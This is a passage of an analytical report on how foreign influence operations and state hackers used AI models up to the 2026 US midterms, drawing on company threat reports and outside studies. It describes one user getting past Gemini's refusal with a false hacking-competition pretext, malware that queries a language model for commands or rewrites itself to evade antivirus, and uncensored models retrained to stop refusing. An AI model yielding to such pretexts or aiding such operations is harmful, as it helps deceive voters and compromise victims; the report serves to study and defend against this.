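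Sponsored Discontent got the highest score in any of the three reports, but AI probably wasn't the main reason. The operator used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them, and established newspapers published the results. The operator had apparently paid to reach those newspapers' readers, since one article was marked as sponsored and the operator had also used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organisation. ChatGPT may still have helped by producing Spanish that an editor would print, but the articles' readers were mostly in Latin America and few could have voted in a US election.

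In October 2025 OpenAI also lowered its score for the Russian operation Stop News from Category 3 to Category 2. It had given the higher score in 2024 largely because of the operation's apparent partnerships with British organisations. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited flaws in the organisations' websites to post announcements of them.

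### November 2025: hackers change, propagandists don't

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), dated 5 November, withdrew part of the verdict in Google's first report, published nine months earlier. It reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

The clearest state case was PROMPTSTEAL, malware that GTIG found the Russian group APT28 using against Ukraine in June. APT28 is another name for Forest Blizzard, the GRU group in the February 2024 reports. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it queried a language model to generate its commands, which ordinary malware carries in its own code. It ran whatever commands the model returned, which collected details of the computer and copied documents, then sent the results to the attackers. It was the first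 malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

This is a real change by the January report's test of novelty. How much it helped APT28 is less clear, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. The potential advantage is that commands written afresh are harder for security software to recognise. Google called such tools "nascent". Another program in the report, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code to evade antivirus software, but it was still experimental and couldn't yet break into anything.

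Attackers had also become better at getting round refusals. When Gemini declined to help one China-linked user exploit a system, the user claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful advice. Google then strengthened the safeguards. APT42 was trying to build a tool that would use databases of personal information to answer plain-language questions, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. Such a tool would be useful for choosing phishing targets, though Google reported no link to an election.

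GTIG saw no comparable shift in influence operations. Operators were still using Gemini for research, writing and translation. Some had asked it to help build tools to automate parts of their work, but GTIG found no evidence that the tools had succeeded, and it could not find articles from these operations online. It concluded that none of this had produced "breakthrough capabilities". That finding is tentative at best, because GTIG could not measure the audience of articles it had not found.

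### A propaganda site before and after AI

A study from outside the companies gives a much better measure of what a propagandist gains from AI. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site began using a language model on about 20 September 2023, so the researchers could compare its articles from before and after. They downloaded nearly everything the site had published before it was exposed that December, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November.

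Until September the site mostly copied articles word for word from RT and partisan American sites such as The Gateway Pundit. Afterwards it took stories largely from Fox News and Russian state media and used the model to rewrite them. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes. One named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author, and others showed instructions to be cynical about NATO or favourable to Trump. The model also seems to have scored stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

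Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This comparison is conservative because Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline and excluded a slow period just before the switch.

To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article sticks to one topic and rises as it spreads over more. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when they used other numbers of topics. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered more subjects. But the site was also drawing on more varied sources, and the language model could give a mainstream story the slant that the site previously had to get from partisan sites.

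In a survey experiment, people read articles from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones, and the site seemed no less credible. DC Weekly therefore more than doubled its output without an apparent loss of quality. The study's main weakness is that the operators also changed their sources at the same time and may have changed other things, such as their staff or budget. The survey also does not show how many real readers the articles had.

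DC Weekly's most successful stories were carefully invented. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The news articles rewritten with AI were mainly there to make the site look genuine to people who followed a link to such a story. They could therefore have helped the operation while attracting almost no engagement themselves, and the companies' usual measure, engagement, would not have captured their contribution.

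These results are consistent with Google's statement that AI increases volume, but they make "modest" look like a poor description of the gain in production. The effect may also vary by medium. Two Six Technologies, a contractor that studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, concluded that the accounts were probably using AI to write better posts, not more of them.

### Models and tools the companies can't see

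DC Weekly's leaked notes pointed to an OpenAI model, whose use OpenAI could in principle detect. The operation behind the site later moved its AI use to where OpenAI could not detect it. Recorded Future (2024), a security firm, calls the wider network CopyCop and traced parts of its infrastructure to Russia. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow and reportedly owns DC Weekly, has denied that the sites were a Russian operation.

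In September 2025, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported that the CopyCop network was probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model themselves, so Meta has no record of the prompts and no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which is what "uncensored" means here. The version CopyCop used is small and much weaker than the best commercial models, but rewriting a news story doesn't require a very capable model.

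CopyCop used these methods on a large scale. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* counts more than 300 fake sites since early 2025, posing as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers. It also treats CopyCop as another name for Storm-1516, the group behind the staged videos of the 2024 US election. Šlerka (2025) described a network of over 100 bogus news sites around Germany's 2025 election, and a video that appeared to show someone destroying ballots cast for the AfD. The German government formally blamed Russia for the Storm-1516 campaign that December, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. OpenAI's evidence on the same election was one Telegram channel and one X account, so anyone relying on its reports would have missed the main Russian campaign. It isn't clear which model, if any, wrote the German sites.

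However, CopyCop doesn't seem to have gained a much bigger audience by running its own models. Recorded Future found the network's methods broadly unchanged, with only marginal improvements in reach, resilience and credibility. In June 2024, the firm had also found that social media users were barely sharing the network's new AI-written articles. These findings are probably the best outside support for the companies' view of audiences, because they concern a skilled group whose prompts the companies couldn't read. Hundreds of plausible sites could still make the occasional invented scandal easier to believe.

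AI companies also can't see what operators do with other firms' image, voice and video tools. For its most elaborate videos of 2025, Stop News had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, such as one praising Russia's role in Africa. The operators split the script into two-sentence snippets, asked ChatGPT to turn each snippet into a prompt for a video generator, and then had it translate the whole script into French. OpenAI could read the scripts and find the finished videos on TikTok and YouTube, but it couldn't tell which company's tool had made them. If the operators had done this work without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had nothing to investigate. The 50 videos on the YouTube channel had about 255,000 views in total, far more than the operation's posts on X drew, though OpenAI saw no sign that the videos spread further.

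The security expert Bruce Schneier expected this problem to grow. In June, his *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) argued that threat reports offer only a "brief window", because hostile groups would be running models on their own computers within a year. CopyCop was probably doing so by September.

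## The reports of 2026 and the US midterms

In a threat report dated 12 February 2026, which covers the last quarter of 2025, Google reached much the same conclusion as before. It wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Google had learned a good deal more about what hackers gained from AI, but almost nothing more about what influence operators gained.

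Google now called language models "essential tools" for the hackers' technical research, targeting and phishing. It could also connect some requests to later attacks, which had not been possible in the first reports of 2024. A group that Google tracks as UNC6418, and has not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. APT42, the Iranian group with a history of targeting US presidential campaigns, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to engage. Google also described "rapport-building phishing", in which a model helps the attacker keep up a believable conversation over several messages before sending anything harmful. This technique would suit an attack on a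 campaign official at least as well as one on a defence contractor.

Operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were using Gemini to produce political satire and other propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google saw no successful automation and again could not find the generated content in circulation, so its conclusion about propaganda is as tentative as it was in November.

### Data centres and a false institute

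OpenAI's first influence cases of the summer came from China and concerned American debates about technology. On 1 June, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) described a cluster of accounts that prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and criticised US data centres on several platforms. A second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", was linked to a network of probably fake accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI put the second campaign in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale because most of the posts it found got little or no engagement, and no genuine account with a large following had repeated the claims.

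Neither campaign was mainly about an election, although people do vote on energy prices and local building projects. OpenAI was also reporting on attacks against itself and its industry. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) argues that the data centre campaign mattered because AI infrastructure is a foundation of US technological leadership. The report also acknowledges that OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully, and that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had. An investigator with no stake in data centres might have given less attention to posts that hardly anyone saw.

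The August case was Russian. It began with AI-generated posts, which led OpenAI's staff to a website of copied academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) identifies the site as that of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The site carried dozens of articles attributed to the wrong authors and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed authors, who had not known the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute defended its legitimacy as a think tank.

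This wasn't chiefly an election operation either, but it shows that AI may account for only a small part of a deception. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models did not generate the website's content, some of which looked like the work of a Slavic-language speaker using machine translation. The operators stole their scholarly reputation and used ChatGPT to write the promotional posts that sent people to the site.

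### Dark Clark

On 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through invented organisations and people. OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark, after one of its fake identities, "Mia Clark", and rated it Category 5. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

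Dark Clark targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Most of its work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but some seemed designed to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and reached it through VPNs. They mostly asked it to write reports on their own activities for an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they sometimes had ChatGPT forge leaked documents and write audio scripts, and that some of this material appeared online. Fact-checkers and officials responded to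 some of the operation's false claims.

The Category 5 rating comes from an episode in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that purported to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superior that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one Polish story led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

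None of the steps that took the story from Lima to a Polish politician needed a language model, and the main recorded use of AI was for paperwork. The operators needed a plausible email address, a school that followed instructions and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians that would make the story news in Warsaw. The high score came from the politician's reaction.

Even the score deserves some caution. The press coverage is public, and a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, but the claim that the operators sent the email comes from the operators themselves. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". OpenAI evidently found the Peruvian story credible, but if the operators had merely read about a school event and claimed it, the operation would not belong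 in Category 5.

The operators' habit of claiming credit for other people's work also makes them harder to identify. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, lists the evidence pointing to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for stunts that others had already traced to it, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Those claims may also have been false, and OpenAI did not conclude that the operators and Politology were the same organisation.

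Dark Clark's most laborious project was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Using the Mia Clark persona, the operators hired local researchers on salary and had them interview experts. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. Much of the material was apparently original research by employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A chatbot could have produced 60 articles in an afternoon, so the decision to pay people suggests the operators wanted something a model couldn't supply, probably real names and a circle of contacts.

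AI may even have left this group worse off. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work "in the same way that a lot of us use AI", and that this helped get them caught. Their superior was also receiving well-written reports of successes, some of which were someone else's work.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists, all presented as Westerners. The articles were mainly about the US-Iran war. OpenAI found that roughly a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, and rated this part of the operation Category 4. The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and a smaller share of these were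 about US domestic politics. The comments got few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category 2.

The activity appeared to OpenAI to be the work of a hired commercial group, which it could not identify. The accounts originated in Iran, but that does not establish whether the Iranian government was the client.

Some of the outlets had large followings. One had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran spread anti-Israel, US disinformation to global media through fake journalists, OpenAI says* (2026), though follower counts do not show how many people read the articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. But the total of nearly 100 overstates how many editors the operation fooled. It includes republished articles, and one persona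 posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

OpenAI found it striking that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. It compared the Iranian journalists to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign in 2017. Linvill gave AI more credit in the Iranian case, telling NPR that it had been "valuable to them above and beyond just being a shortcut" because it gave them English that legitimate outlets would publish. Linvill said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

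The two views are compatible, and the operation's pace helps to show why. A hundred articles in about 15 months is fewer than seven a month, or roughly one for each invented journalist, and one fluent writer could keep that up. ChatGPT therefore probably helped by sparing the operators the need to find a fluent writer who knew how to pitch an American or British editor and was willing to work under false names. Finding such writers was evidently not an obstacle for Russia in 2017, but it may have been the main one for a contractor in Iran, so the same model could help one group modestly and another a good deal.

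### Writing more or reaching more

In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo distinguished between producing content and distributing it, and most of the low scores in OpenAI's reports fit that distinction. OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, and it saw that those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

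A hypothetical example shows why. A campaign's total views are the number of items multiplied by the average views per item. Suppose a network publishes 10 posts a week, each seen 200 times, for a total of 2,000 views. If AI lets it publish ten times as many posts and the average stays the same, the total rises to 20,000. If another operation places a single article with an outlet that has two million Facebook followers, and 2% of them see the link, it reaches 40,000 people.

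| Illustrative case | Items | Views per item | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Fake accounts with AI | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| One placed article | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Even after the tenfold increase, the network has only half the article's audience. At 300 posts a week it would get more views than the article, so placing an article doesn't always draw the larger audience. But the posts' views probably count for less, because some come from the network's own accounts and the same few people may see many of the posts.

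OpenAI's pattern is partly built into the measure if "further" means a higher category on the Breakout Scale, because the scale puts any operation that mainstream media amplify in Category 4. The pattern also doesn't show that media placement would work for everyone, because groups able to get articles past an editor are likely to be more competent in other ways.

Bogus Bylines also complicates Nimmo's distinction. A good pitch and a publishable article give a stranger access to somebody else's readers, so AI that helps write them also helps with distribution.

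State media can solve the distribution problem more easily because they already own their channels. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had used its model, Claude, to make content for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the country's 2025 election. This case is more directly tied to an election than anything in OpenAI's reports from that summer. Cheaper production could also matter more here, because a broadcaster can show every extra item to its existing audience.

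### The case that uplift is growing

AI may let more groups run influence operations before it makes the best operations more capable. If a model can replace the translator, the copywriter and part of the technical staff, smaller groups and hired firms can afford work that once needed a government's budget. A2Z in 2024 and Bogus Bylines in 2026 both looked commercial. This kind of growth would appear as a larger number of mediocre operations rather than a higher score for any single one. The companies' reports are a poor measure of it, because a rise in the number of cases could equally come from better detection.

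AI may also help with planning and targeting. The best available evidence is Google's evidence on hackers, since UNC6418 asked about accounts and then attacked them. A propagandist could use the same kind of research to choose which editors or local officials to approach. Dark Clark's email to schools in Lima was this kind of targeting, because someone had to know which authority the schools would obey.

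The larger fear is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will run whole campaigns. In February Google reported growing interest in agents among state hackers and criminals, but it had not yet seen anyone using them in real attacks. That evidence dates from the end of 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. But in Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, both active in 2026, people still ran the operations and asked ChatGPT for help with parts of them.

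Experiments suggest that such agents could be persuasive if they got people's attention. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This evidence suggests that the quality of the argument no longer limits influence operations.

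Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade.

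Influence operators can hide who they are while arguing openly, so the experiment does not show that only honest persuasion works. The stealthy chatbot resembles an assistant that people use for other purposes and that a government has tampered with, and the result there is reassuring. A fake American who argues openly about tariffs is closer to the 21-point condition, provided people are willing to talk to them. Participants in the experiment had agreed to have the conversation, whereas the Iranian operators posted comments in batches and got few replies.

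The experiments support the companies' emphasis on distribution, but they also show how much could change if distribution were no longer an obstacle. An AI agent that found people willing to talk and spoke to each one privately might persuade many without producing a popular post. The companies' 2026 reports describe nothing like this in politics.

### What was known about the midterms

Before Americans voted on 3 November, there was little public evidence of foreign groups using AI to target the midterms. China-linked accounts had tried to join arguments over data centres and tariffs but got almost no response. A smaller share of the Iranian comments was about US politics. APT42 was using Gemini to prepare approaches to its targets. OpenAI's largest case of the year was in Latin America.

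That could mean that foreign groups did little, or that they used tools nobody was monitoring, as Russia's CopyCop network probably did. Lautman notes that in July 2026 the investigative group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. INPACT did not link those accounts to Dark Clark. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have seen all of that work from its own records.

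In 2024 the public also learned about foreign interference from US agencies, which exposed Iran's theft of Trump campaign documents before the election. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and that August the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. The agencies have since stopped issuing public warnings about foreign interference in elections.

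The companies' reports therefore matter more than they did two years ago, and there are fewer other sources to check them against. An intelligence agency can intercept an operator's messages to a superior regardless of which model the operator uses, but OpenAI could read Dark Clark's reports only because the operators wrote them in ChatGPT.

By early December, no company seems to have published a full account of foreign AI use in the midterms. Bogus Bylines was still getting articles published in October, the month OpenAI exposed it.
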